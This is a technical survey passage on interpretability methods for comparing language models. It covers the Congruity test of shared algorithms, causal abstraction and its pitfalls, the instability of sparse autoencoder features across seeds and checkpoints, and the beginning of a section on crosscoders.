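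None of these transfers works directly between models of different sizes. Their heads don't match, and a 1,024-number vector from Pythia-410m doesn't fit Pythia-160m's 768-number residual stream. Pythia-1b and Pythia-1.4b both have residual streams 2,048 numbers wide, so a program could copy a vector from one to the other without an error. But the models trained from different starting weights, so the same numbers would most likely mean something else in the second model, as they would between two models of the same size trained from different seeds. A failed transfer between such models is therefore no evidence that their algorithms differ, unless the researcher can first translate one model's activations into the other's.

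## Testing whether two models share an algorithm without describing it

The path-patching ratios can show that two Pythia models solve IOI in the same steps, but only because someone had already worked out those steps. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to test whether two models have the same interpretation without finding out what it is. By "interpretation" they mean the algorithm that explains a model's behaviour on a task. If a small model and a large one passed the test, a researcher could study the small one and apply the explanation to both.

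The test is based on the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. It therefore compares two sets of models, each containing variants of one original model. Sun and Toneva compare sets because one circuit can fit many algorithms, and vice versa.

### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. For IOI, a simple algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. "John and Mary … John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", so its order is ABAB. If a researcher runs the algorithm on this prompt but sets the variable to its value from an ABBA prompt, the algorithm outputs "John" instead.

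The researcher then does the same in the network, by copying in the activations thought to hold the variable from a run on the ABBA prompt. If the network also switches to "John", its output matches the algorithm's. The share of swaps for which the two outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used such swaps to compare an algorithm for classifying how two sentences are related with networks that perform the same task.

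The swap requires an alignment between the algorithm and the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines an alignment as a division of the network's components into one group for each of the algorithm's variables and one group for the remaining components. It also includes a function that converts the activations of each variable's group into a value of that variable. But a variable may be spread over many neurons that also do other things. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which handles this by learning a rotation of the activations that puts the variable into a few coordinates of its own.

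### Many algorithms for one circuit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit.

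They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when run alone. On average, each circuit had about 536 complete ways to label its neurons with logic gates consistent with their activations, for a total of more than 45,000. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that agreed with either one on every swap. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm. So the relation between circuits and interpretations is many-to-many.

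These numbers are high partly because XOR is so simple. It has only four input combinations, so many different gates can fit the same neuron. Training networks on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. But the number rose sharply with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

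Méloux and colleagues say their results may not carry over to language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear there should show why. Repeated extraction already gives different circuits for the same task in GPT-2 and Pythia, but no one can list every interpretation of those circuits. If two researchers describe two models with the same algorithm, that algorithm may be only one of many that fit each model.

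### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

A sufficiently flexible alignment can make almost any algorithm fit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, provided that the alignment map can be any reversible function and five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
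- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions matter most. Because the activations still contain the whole input, a complex enough map can solve the task itself by calculating what the algorithm would output after a swap, then producing activations that make the network output the same thing.

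Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used nonlinear maps to align the ABAB–ABBA algorithm with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters, and reached perfect interchange accuracy even when the models' weights were random. With a rotation, accuracy on Pythia-410m rose roughly as the model's own performance improved, and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. The nonlinear maps also failed when the test prompts used names that were not in the data used to fit the map. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check, although the researchers have no formal argument for preferring linear maps.

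Linear maps can also produce a false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained an alignment on Pythia-1b for a rule that English doesn't have, where a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. The model has one direction that separates the subjects by gender and another that makes plural verbs more likely. A linear map slightly more flexible than a rotation joined the two, so that swapping "gender" changed the verb. The same type of map found a "carry the one" variable for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. But removing the two dimensions the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them for addition.

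These results limit what Sun and Toneva's principle can mean. If every alignment were allowed, every model with the right outputs would implement every interpretation, and all interpretations would be equivalent. Sun and Toneva prove a similar result, that two models count as equivalent whenever their outputs agree unless the level of description is fixed in advance. In practice, they fix the level by choosing which alterations to a model should leave its interpretation unchanged.

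### The Congruity algorithm

Sun and Toneva's algorithm, Congruity, takes two models, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, and a number of rounds, *n*. It starts with a count *s* of zero and does the following in each round:

1. Make two variants of *h*<sub>1</sub> by altering components outside its circuit. These should have the same interpretation as *h*<sub>1</sub>, because the altered components don't contribute to the task.
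2. Make two variants of *h*<sub>2</sub> in the same way.
3. Run the variants on the task's prompts and record their hidden activations.
4. Add 1 to *s* if the first variant of *h*<sub>1</sub> is at least as close to the other variant of *h*<sub>1</sub> as it is to a variant of *h*<sub>2</sub>.
5. Add 1 to *s* if the first variant of *h*<sub>2</sub> is at least as close to the other variant of *h*<sub>2</sub> as it is to a variant of *h*<sub>1</sub>.

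The final score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

Each round adds 0, 1 or 2 to *s*, so *s*/*n* lies between 0 and 2. If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so *s*/*n* and the score are both close to 1. If variants are always closest to others in their own set, *s*/*n* is 2 and the score is 0.

| Case | Step 4 adds 1 | Step 5 adds 1 | *s*/*n* | Score |
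|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable sets | Half the time | Half the time | 1 | 1 |
| Fully distinct sets | Always | Always | 2 | 0 |
| One tight set, one scattered set | Always | Never | 1 | 1 |

The last case is a weakness of the formula. Suppose variants of *h*<sub>1</sub> are 0.1 apart, variants of *h*<sub>2</sub> are 1.4 apart, and every variant of one is 1.0 from every variant of the other. Step 4 always adds 1 and step 5 never does, so the score is a perfect 1, even though these distances are enough to tell the two sets apart. Reporting the results of steps 4 and 5 separately would reveal this.

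The distance is the error left after the best linear map from one model's activations to the other's. If *H*<sub>1</sub> and *H*<sub>2</sub> hold the activations from all layers of the two models, then

$$d_{\text{repr}} = \max\left(\inf_{\lVert A\rVert\le 1}\lVert A H_1 - H_2\rVert,\; \inf_{\lVert B\rVert\le 1}\lVert H_1 - B H_2\rVert\right)$$

where *A* and *B* are linear maps that may rotate or shrink the activations but not stretch them. Taking the larger error means that each model's activations have to predict the other's. The maps can also connect models of different widths.

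The restriction on stretching matters when there are few prompts. GPT-2 small has 9,216 activations per token position, counting 768 for each of its 12 layers. With one position from each of 200 sentences, an unrestricted linear map could almost certainly reproduce any other model's activations exactly, so every distance would be zero. (Fitting the map on some sentences and testing it on others would also prevent this.) But the restriction makes the distance depend on scale, which CKA does not. If one model's activations were exactly double another's, no permitted map could turn the smaller set into the larger, although both carry the same information.

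### Six algorithms for one task

Sun and Toneva first tried Congruity on a task where they knew the right answers. Given ten numbers between 1 and 10, a model must decide whether each number appears exactly once. They wrote six algorithms. Four sort the list and then check it, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates. One of these replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any two counts are equal.

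They compiled each algorithm into a transformer, then trained 100 variants of it so that interventions on a variant had the same effects as interventions on the compiled model. The variants had two to six layers and 32 to 2,048 dimensions. All 600 variants were at least 96% accurate.

Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm and low between variants of different algorithms. It averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms. Sun and Toneva suggest that intermediate scores could indicate partly similar algorithms. But if the 0.43 includes each algorithm's score with itself, and those scores are close to 1, the average between different sorting algorithms was only about 0.24.

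This is the best evidence for the method. All the models learned the same task and their architectures varied widely, so neither the task nor the architecture explains the result. However, the test favours the method because training forced the variants of each algorithm to have the same intermediate variables as one compiled model. Two language models that happen to use the same algorithm have not been trained this way, so their activations could be much harder to match.

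### GPT-2 and Pythia on IOI

Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 small and medium with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on IOI. They made ten variants of each model and measured distances on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other.

If *s*/*n* was above 1 for these pairs, a score of 0.13 means variants were closer to their own kind in about 94% of comparisons. A score of 0.92 means they were closer in only 54%.

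The second figure is surprising because each variant in this test is the original network with some of its attention heads patched, not a separately trained model. Sun and Toneva replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with those from a prompt in which the two names were swapped. Two patched copies of Pythia-160m were often not much closer to each other than to Pythia-2.8b. This could mean that the distance measure picks up something the two models share on this task, or that the patching changed the activations a great deal. GPT-2 small has 118 heads outside the 26-head IOI circuit, and patching many of them would increase the distance between a model's variants, making step 4 or 5 less likely to add 1. Repeating the test with fewer patched heads would show how much the score depends on the number patched.

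The method also needs a starting circuit, or at least a list of components that don't matter. Sun and Toneva note that this list is easier to get than a minimal circuit, because a researcher can score each component separately. But components that don't matter individually can matter together, as redundant heads do, and two extractions from one model can disagree about which components belong to the circuit. Checking that every variant still does the task would catch the worst failures, though a variant could keep its accuracy by switching to a backup mechanism.

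The reference answers come from earlier circuit studies, which Sun and Toneva take to show that GPT-2 small and medium share one interpretation and all the Pythia models share another. Whether this is right depends on the level of detail. At the level of the IOI circuit's three main steps, the two families use the same algorithm, so a score of 0.13 is wrong. At a finer level, the families differ in how copy-suppression heads affect the answer, but the Pythia models also differ among themselves, since only the larger ones use duplicate-token heads. Sun and Toneva conclude that interpreting Pythia-160m is enough to understand Pythia-2.8b on this task, but someone who interpreted only the smaller model would miss the duplicate-token heads.

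### Shared training or a shared algorithm

The IOI scores could also reflect how the models were designed and trained. The Pythia models share their training data, tokenizer and overall design, and so do the two GPT-2 models. Either this common background or a shared algorithm would give high scores within families and low scores between them. But common background doesn't explain well why Pythia-160m had unusually high congruity with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410m with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know the reason, but suggest that the name movers may be similar.

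Their comparison of GPT-2 with itself on two tasks gives more reason for concern. The tasks were next-token prediction and naming a word's part of speech from examples. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens, higher than the average among the four sorting algorithms. It was higher still for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which the researchers had expected to depend more on grammar. The 0.48 may mean that the tasks share some processing, but both sets of activations come from the same weights, which alone could make them easy to map onto each other.

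Similar activations don't guarantee similar computations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, where they could describe every optimal solution exactly. As with a head's query and key weights, multiplying the first layer by an invertible matrix and undoing this in the second changes the hidden activations but not the output. The hidden layer can also carry information that the output ignores. For example, they made one network's hidden activations form the outline of an elephant while it still did its task perfectly. Conversely, two networks can have identical hidden activations and compute different things from them.

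Some solutions are more likely than others, though. Braun and colleagues found that networks which tolerate noise in their weights must represent inputs in a way that reflects the task. If ordinary training favours such networks, similar activations would be better evidence that two models compute similar functions, but still not evidence that they use the same algorithm.

Checkpoints from one training run would be a harder test for Congruity. At 4 billion tokens, Pythia-160m has not yet learned to suppress the repeated name in IOI prompts. This checkpoint shares its architecture, tokenizer and initial weights with the finished model, but processes the prompts differently. If Congruity gave this pair a low score and pairs of late checkpoints high scores, that would be evidence that it detects more than a common origin.

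### What the bounds establish

Sun and Toneva support the method with two inequalities. They define the distance between two interpretations, *d*<sub>interp</sub>, by comparing their sets of implementations. For each implementation in one set, one finds the nearest implementation in the other, and *d*<sub>interp</sub> is the largest of these gaps in either direction. The first inequality gives an upper limit:

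$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + 2\omega + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$$

The second gives a lower limit. If two interpretations are equivalent to within *ε*, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{\text{Lip}(\rho) + 1}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *κ*<sub>1</sub>, *κ*<sub>2</sub> | The largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation |
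| *δ*<sub>1</sub>, *δ*<sub>2</sub> | The error in predicting a layer's activations linearly from the model's output, or the output from the activations |
| Δ | A limit on how much the two models' outputs differ |
| *ω* | The error in recovering the relevant parts of the circuit from the activations |
| Lip(*ρ*) | The most that the activations can change for a given change in the circuit |

Two models with similar activations have similar interpretations if each interpretation has only a narrow range of implementations. Two models with very different activations can't have nearly the same interpretation unless the error terms account for the difference.

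Both results assume that the outputs differ by a limited amount and that a small change to a circuit causes only a proportionate change in its activations. The upper limit also assumes that the activations determine, up to *ω*, the parts of the circuit that count towards the distance. It further requires at least one implementation of the second interpretation to fit the first model's architecture and to have activations about as predictable from its output.

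The upper limit is often too loose to be useful. If implementations of each interpretation can be up to 1 apart, the limit is at least 2, even for models with identical activations. Sun and Toneva note that a more abstract interpretation has more varied implementations. Many networks fit the description "copies the name that isn't repeated", so *κ* would be large for the kind of description that people find easiest to use.

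A more serious problem is that the lower limit can't rule out equivalence for any pair of models that meets its assumptions, because its numerator is never positive. As a step in the proof, the paper shows that *d*<sub>repr</sub> is at most *δ*<sub>1</sub> + *δ*<sub>2</sub> + Δ. One can map the first model's activations to its output, treat that as the second model's output, and map it to the second model's activations, and the errors add up to no more than this sum. For example, if *δ*<sub>1</sub> and *δ*<sub>2</sub> are 0.2 and Δ is 0.1, *d*<sub>repr</sub> is at most 0.5, so the lower limit on *ε* is zero or negative.

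Sun and Toneva describe representation similarity as necessary and sufficient for interpretive equivalence. These two inequalities don't establish that, so the evidence for Congruity comes from the experiments, mainly the one with six known algorithms.

### Exchanging activations between models

Congruity alters models to produce variants, but it compares them only by how well their activations match. A causal comparison puts one model's activations into the other to test whether the second model can use them. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) does this, even for models of different widths. It learns a rotation for each model so that the information relevant to behaviour occupies the same number of coordinates in both. It then copies those coordinates from one model to the other, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the second model.

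Grant tested this mostly on small networks that read a series of objects and then produce the same number of responses. If one network has counted five objects and another has counted three, copying the first network's count into the second should make the second produce five responses. Grant trained and tested the rotations on transfers in both directions, so that a translation that works in only one direction would not count as a match. With this method, Grant found that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on their task.

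To compare a specific variable such as the count, the researcher must know what the second model should do after the transfer, so this version needs at least a partial description of the algorithm. The learned rotations could also match unrelated directions, as the alignment did for gender and verb number. Testing the rotations on new inputs would catch some false matches, and removing the shared coordinates from each model would catch others. If removing them barely changes a model's performance, the model probably wasn't relying on them.

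## Matching sparse features learned separately in each model

An attention head or MLP block can do several jobs at once, so matching whole components between two models can miss differences inside them. Some researchers therefore build circuits from sparse features, which are finer-grained. But features are harder to match than heads because they come from a second network trained separately on each model, and that training adds its own randomness.

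### Where features come from

The second network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It reads activations from one place in a language model, such as the residual stream after layer 6, and learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

Here *x* is the activation and *x̂* is its reconstruction. Feature *i* has a fixed decoder direction *d<sub>i</sub>* and an activation *z<sub>i</sub>* that varies from token to token. The function *σ* sets most of the *z<sub>i</sub>* to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest values, while a ReLU SAE keeps every positive value and is trained with an L1 penalty on their sum, which tends to reduce how many are positive. The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary.

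An attention head keeps its place in the weights throughout training, but an SAE feature's number is only its place in an arbitrary order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that reordering an SAE's features leaves its output unchanged, just as reordering the heads in a layer leaves the layer's output unchanged. Feature 512 at one checkpoint therefore has no special connection to feature 512 at the next, unless the two SAEs started from the same weights.

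### Pairing features

Researchers match features either by direction or by behaviour. Matching by direction uses the cosine similarity between the features' decoder directions. This requires both models to use the same coordinates, so it suits neighbouring checkpoints of one run. It fails for models trained from different seeds, whose activation spaces may be rotated relative to each other, and it is undefined for models of different widths.

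The second method runs both models on the same text and correlates the activations of a feature from one model with those of a feature from the other over all tokens. Like a comparison of attention patterns, it works for models with different seeds and widths but needs a shared tokenizer. *Towards Universality* used it to compare Pythia and Mamba over a million tokens.

Either method gives a table of similarities between the features in the two dictionaries. The researcher then finds each feature's best match, or the best one-to-one assignment, and reports the share of features whose similarity to their match exceeds a threshold.

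The result can depend on that threshold. Suppose each dictionary has five features, and the best matches between two checkpoints have cosines of 0.95, 0.82, 0.74, 0.68 and 0.31. As a baseline, the researcher trains a second SAE on the first checkpoint, and the best matches between that checkpoint's two SAEs have cosines of 0.93, 0.78, 0.76, 0.72 and 0.35.

| Threshold | Shared between checkpoints | Shared between two SAEs for one checkpoint |
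|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.70 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.80 | 40% | 20% |

At a matching threshold of 0.65, the checkpoints differ no more than two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint do. At 0.70 the features seem to have changed between checkpoints, and at 0.80 the checkpoints look more alike than the two SAEs from the same checkpoint. Plotting the share of matched features over a range of thresholds would show that the conclusion depends on the threshold.

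### Two dictionaries for the same model

The baseline matters because SAEs trained on the same model can learn quite different features. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP block in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. The researchers matched features one-to-one by encoder weights and again by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features qualified, and 30% did in a larger SAE for Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs for the Pythia block, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear meanings, so they weren't all noise.

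The overlap also depended on the SAE's settings. It was lower with larger dictionaries and with more active features per token, and higher with longer training. Using a larger dictionary for a larger model may therefore worsen the match for reasons unrelated to the model.

Using the same starting weights for every SAE probably makes their features match more closely. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from one seed. They suspect that this helped another team match features between neighbouring layers. If the SAEs for two checkpoints share a seed but the baseline SAEs don't, the checkpoints will look too similar.

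In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual features reappear across separately trained SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same GPT-2 activations, and counted two features as a match if their decoder cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, so the measure depends on what the model has learned.

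The share of stable features depended heavily on the type of SAE. A ReLU SAE with about 62 active features per token had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately than a TopK SAE with 64.

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage to the model's predictions. A plain count of stable features gives a rare feature the same weight as a common one, so it can make the part of the dictionary that matters most look less stable than it is. Weighting features by how often they fire would reduce this distortion.

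Some unstable features may be different descriptions of the same structure. If several features lie in one plane, many pairs of directions describe it equally well, and each SAE may learn a different pair. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 80 unrestricted directions and 20 confined to a plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

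In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also described another SAE's unstable features well. But the space they span has an effective dimension about 60% that of the full activation space, and a random subspace of that size would already capture about 60% of a direction's squared length.

### Massive activations and the most important features

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models, the features that mattered most to the model were less likely than others to have a match in a second SAE. They ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. They counted a feature as shared if any feature in the other SAE had a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, so several features could match the same one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had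 no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

They traced this to massive activations, enormous values that a few coordinates of the residual stream take at a few tokens, often the first. In the middle layers of the models they studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along one direction, the first principal component. An SAE can reconstruct this direction from one feature, or from several whose components in other directions cancel.

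Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0, 0). One SAE might use the features (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), and another might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Each pair adds up to (1.2, 0, 0), but every cosine between the two SAEs' features is 0.36, so none of them match. Removing one feature of a pair also leaves the other feature's 0.8 or −0.8 component uncancelled, which explains why these features look so important.

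The TopK SAE objective doesn't favour one solution over another. An L1 penalty would favour a single feature along the dominant direction, because a single feature needs a total activation of 1.2 and a pair needs 2. Consistent with this, the top 50 features of ReLU SAEs trained with the penalty had sharing rates of 95% to 100% in every model.

Delisle and Tan also removed the dominant direction before training TopK SAEs, then added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the sharing rate of the top 50 features rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Excluding features with any substantial component along that direction from the ranking worked nearly as well and needed no retraining. Sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain the poor match among the top features but not the general variation between SAEs.

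This matters for circuits because researchers often select features by their effect when ablated. In Pythia-160M, the top 50 features of two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint had a sharing rate of about 9%, so researchers could infer almost nothing about training from a similarly low rate between two checkpoints.

Correlating activations could instead produce too many matches. In Llama-3.1-8B, 62 of the features that rebuild the dominant direction fire almost only on the start-of-text marker. Only 3% of them have a match by cosine similarity, but almost any of them could match any other by correlation.

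### Whether matched features do the same job

Two features with a high cosine write in similar directions but may fire on different tokens. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested matches by their effects in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its match from another SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

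| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 51% | 41% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% |

None of the pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches. At layer 11 of DINOv2, halving the dictionary raised both shares by almost 30 percentage points.

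Comparing what two features add at the SAE's own layer predicted the outcome for about 99% of pairs, without running the rest of the model. This error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where *c* is the decoder cosine, *ρ* is the cosine between the two features' activations over all tokens, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even at the best possible *r*, the error is 1 − *c*²*ρ*², so it can be 0.25 or less only if *cρ* is at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 can't reach that, even if they fire in perfect proportion. The usual threshold of 0.7 is therefore lenient if "the same feature" means one that does the same thing when removed.

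Feature splitting could also hide a match. A feature in a small dictionary may correspond to several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a feature for months may split into one for spring months and one for autumn months. If the general feature's direction is the average of two specific ones at right angles, its cosine with each is 0.71, just above the usual threshold. With three, the cosine is 0.58, so the general feature seems to have disappeared. Correlations fall in the same way if the specific features divide the general one's tokens equally.

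To test for splitting, Li replaced each single match with a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE. With this change, only 41 to 62 more of the 2,560 pairs passed in each of the three main settings. Splitting therefore explains few of the failures between dictionaries of equal size, though it may matter more when the sizes differ.

### Following features through training

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, followed features across checkpoints without having to match them. Their method, SAE-Track, initializes each checkpoint's SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE and trains it only briefly, so a feature keeps the same index. For Pythia-410M, the first SAE trained on 300 million tokens and later ones on 5 to 15 million.

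As with attention heads, the same feature number can come to represent something else during training. One feature first responded to both meanings of "firm", the adjective and the noun for a company, but by the end of training it responded mainly to companies. Features' directions also kept drifting after their meanings had settled.

Starting each SAE from its predecessor probably biases the results towards continuity. Xu and colleagues saw the same overall pattern when they tracked backwards from the final checkpoint, so it doesn't depend on the direction of tracking, but each SAE still started from a neighbouring checkpoint's SAE. Training a few SAEs from scratch and matching them to the tracked ones would show how much of the continuity comes from the method. Xu and colleagues describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying feature dynamics, not for enforcing strict tracking.

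Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, instead trained independent SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They paired features one-to-one and accepted a match if the activations had a correlation of at least 0.5. In Pythia-160M, 51 features persisted through most of training, and 37 of them were already present at step 1,000. At that step, the 37 features already had firing patterns that resembled their final ones. Their decoder directions had almost no similarity to the final directions, so matching by cosine similarity would have missed them.

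These features' firing patterns settle early partly because the researchers chose features that fire stably. The drift in direction is more convincing because they did not select for it, and Xu and colleagues found a similar drift with a different method.

Variation between SAEs can also make a feature seem to disappear when the model still has it. Suppose the model keeps a feature throughout training, but each new SAE has a 75% chance of finding it, given that the last one did. Tracking the feature through six checkpoints requires five successful matches in a row, which would happen 24% of the time. When Stecher and colleagues repeated the study with other seeds, the number of persistent features varied by at most 12%, but two runs can have similar numbers of persistent features without having the same ones.

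They also ignored features active on fewer than 0.5% of the sampled tokens. That left 2,408 features in the four final dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 1% of the total, so the results describe unusually common features. The filter does prevent one kind of false match. Two rare features that each fire on only one token in the sample have a correlation of exactly 1 if it is the same token.

Real changes in the activations can be abrupt. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in the last layer of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39, while the model's loss kept improving. Training the SAE ten times longer gave almost the same number at the end of training, so a poorly trained SAE doesn't explain the fall. In the same period, the layer's largest activations shrank to about a seventh of their former size. The form of the layer's activations had changed, but a researcher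 comparing only features might conclude that the layer had lost most of what it had learned.

### Comparing feature spaces across models

In an early comparison of models of different sizes, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested whether paired features are arranged similarly in each model (*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*). They paired features by correlation, then compared the two sets of decoder directions using measures that ignore rotation. One measure, SVCCA, finds linear combinations of each set's main directions that correlate most strongly across the two sets, then averages the correlations. It gave 0.70 between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A second measure, based on the distances between features within each model, gave only 0.195.

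These scores cover only selected features from each dictionary. Lan and colleagues dropped features that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. Usually only 10% to 30% of pairs remained, and removing the punctuation and padding features raised the scores considerably. The remaining pairs score much better than the random baseline, but this doesn't show that the two dictionaries are similar as a whole.

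### From paired features to circuits

An edge between two features can be compared across models only if both features have a match in the other model. If 42% of the features in each layer have a match, independently of one another, then about 18% of edges can be compared, and only about 7% of chains of three features. The remaining edges aren't evidence that the circuits differ, because there is nothing to compare them with.

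Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, compared graphs of features between SAEs with different seeds, all trained on Pythia-70M. The edges run from the features of one layer to those of the next, and their strengths are the entries of

$$W = E\,J\,D$$

*D* contains the first layer's decoder directions, *E* contains the next layer's encoder weights, and *J* describes how a small change in the first layer's activations alters the next layer's. Li carries a graph from one SAE seed to another by writing each feature of *A* as a combination of a few features of *B*, with *D<sub>A</sub>* ≈ *D<sub>B</sub>M* and *E<sub>A</sub>* ≈ *N E<sub>B</sub>*. Substituting these gives *W<sub>A</sub>* ≈ *N W<sub>B</sub>M*. Unlike one-to-one matching, this allows for feature splitting, because *M* and *N* can link one feature to several.

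The transferred graphs lost much of their content when each SAE kept only its own active features, and the lost content was in features just below the cut-off. The public SAEs for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token, so a feature can drop out of the graph by falling from 16th to 17th place. In the main pair of SAEs, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer 84% of the time. Comparing features' scores before the cut-off is applied would prevent some of these apparent differences.

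Li used the same language model throughout, so *J* was the same for both graphs and only the SAEs differed. Between two checkpoints *J* changes too, and a comparison of circuits should measure that change. Transfers between several SAEs for one checkpoint could serve as the repeat baseline.

The equations for *D* and *E* don't work for models of different widths, so the researcher would have to pair features by correlation or learn a map between the activation spaces. A crosscoder avoids the pairing by learning one set of features for both models.

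Two circuits could match feature for feature and still differ in whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct. In the main pair of public SAEs for Pythia-70M, the unreconstructed part is 12.5% of the variance in one layer and 14.8% in the next.

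## Learning one set of features for several checkpoints with crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of several checkpoints or models at once and learns a single list of features for all of them. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. When sparse autoencoders are trained separately, each produces its own list, and a researcher then has to work out which features correspond. A crosscoder removes this matching step, but its design can make a shared feature look exclusive to one checkpoint, or make two different features look like one.

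### One activation, several decoders

All the models in the comparison read the same text. For a token *x*, let *a<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) be the activation of model *c* at the chosen layer. The crosscoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c W^{c}_{\text{enc}}\,a_c(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big) \qquad\qquad \hat a_c(x) = b^{c}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^{\,c}$$

Each model has its own encoder weights, but the crosscoder adds the encoders' outputs together, so a feature has a single activation *f<sub>i</sub>* at each token. It also has a separate decoder direction *d<sub>i</sub><sup>c</sup>* for each model, which turns the shared activation back into that model's own activation. The basic training loss is

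$$L = \sum_c \lVert a_c - \hat a_c\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i \sum_c \lVert d_i^{\,c}\rVert$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction in any of the models. The second keeps most activations at zero. It multiplies each activation by the lengths of the feature's decoders, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoders.

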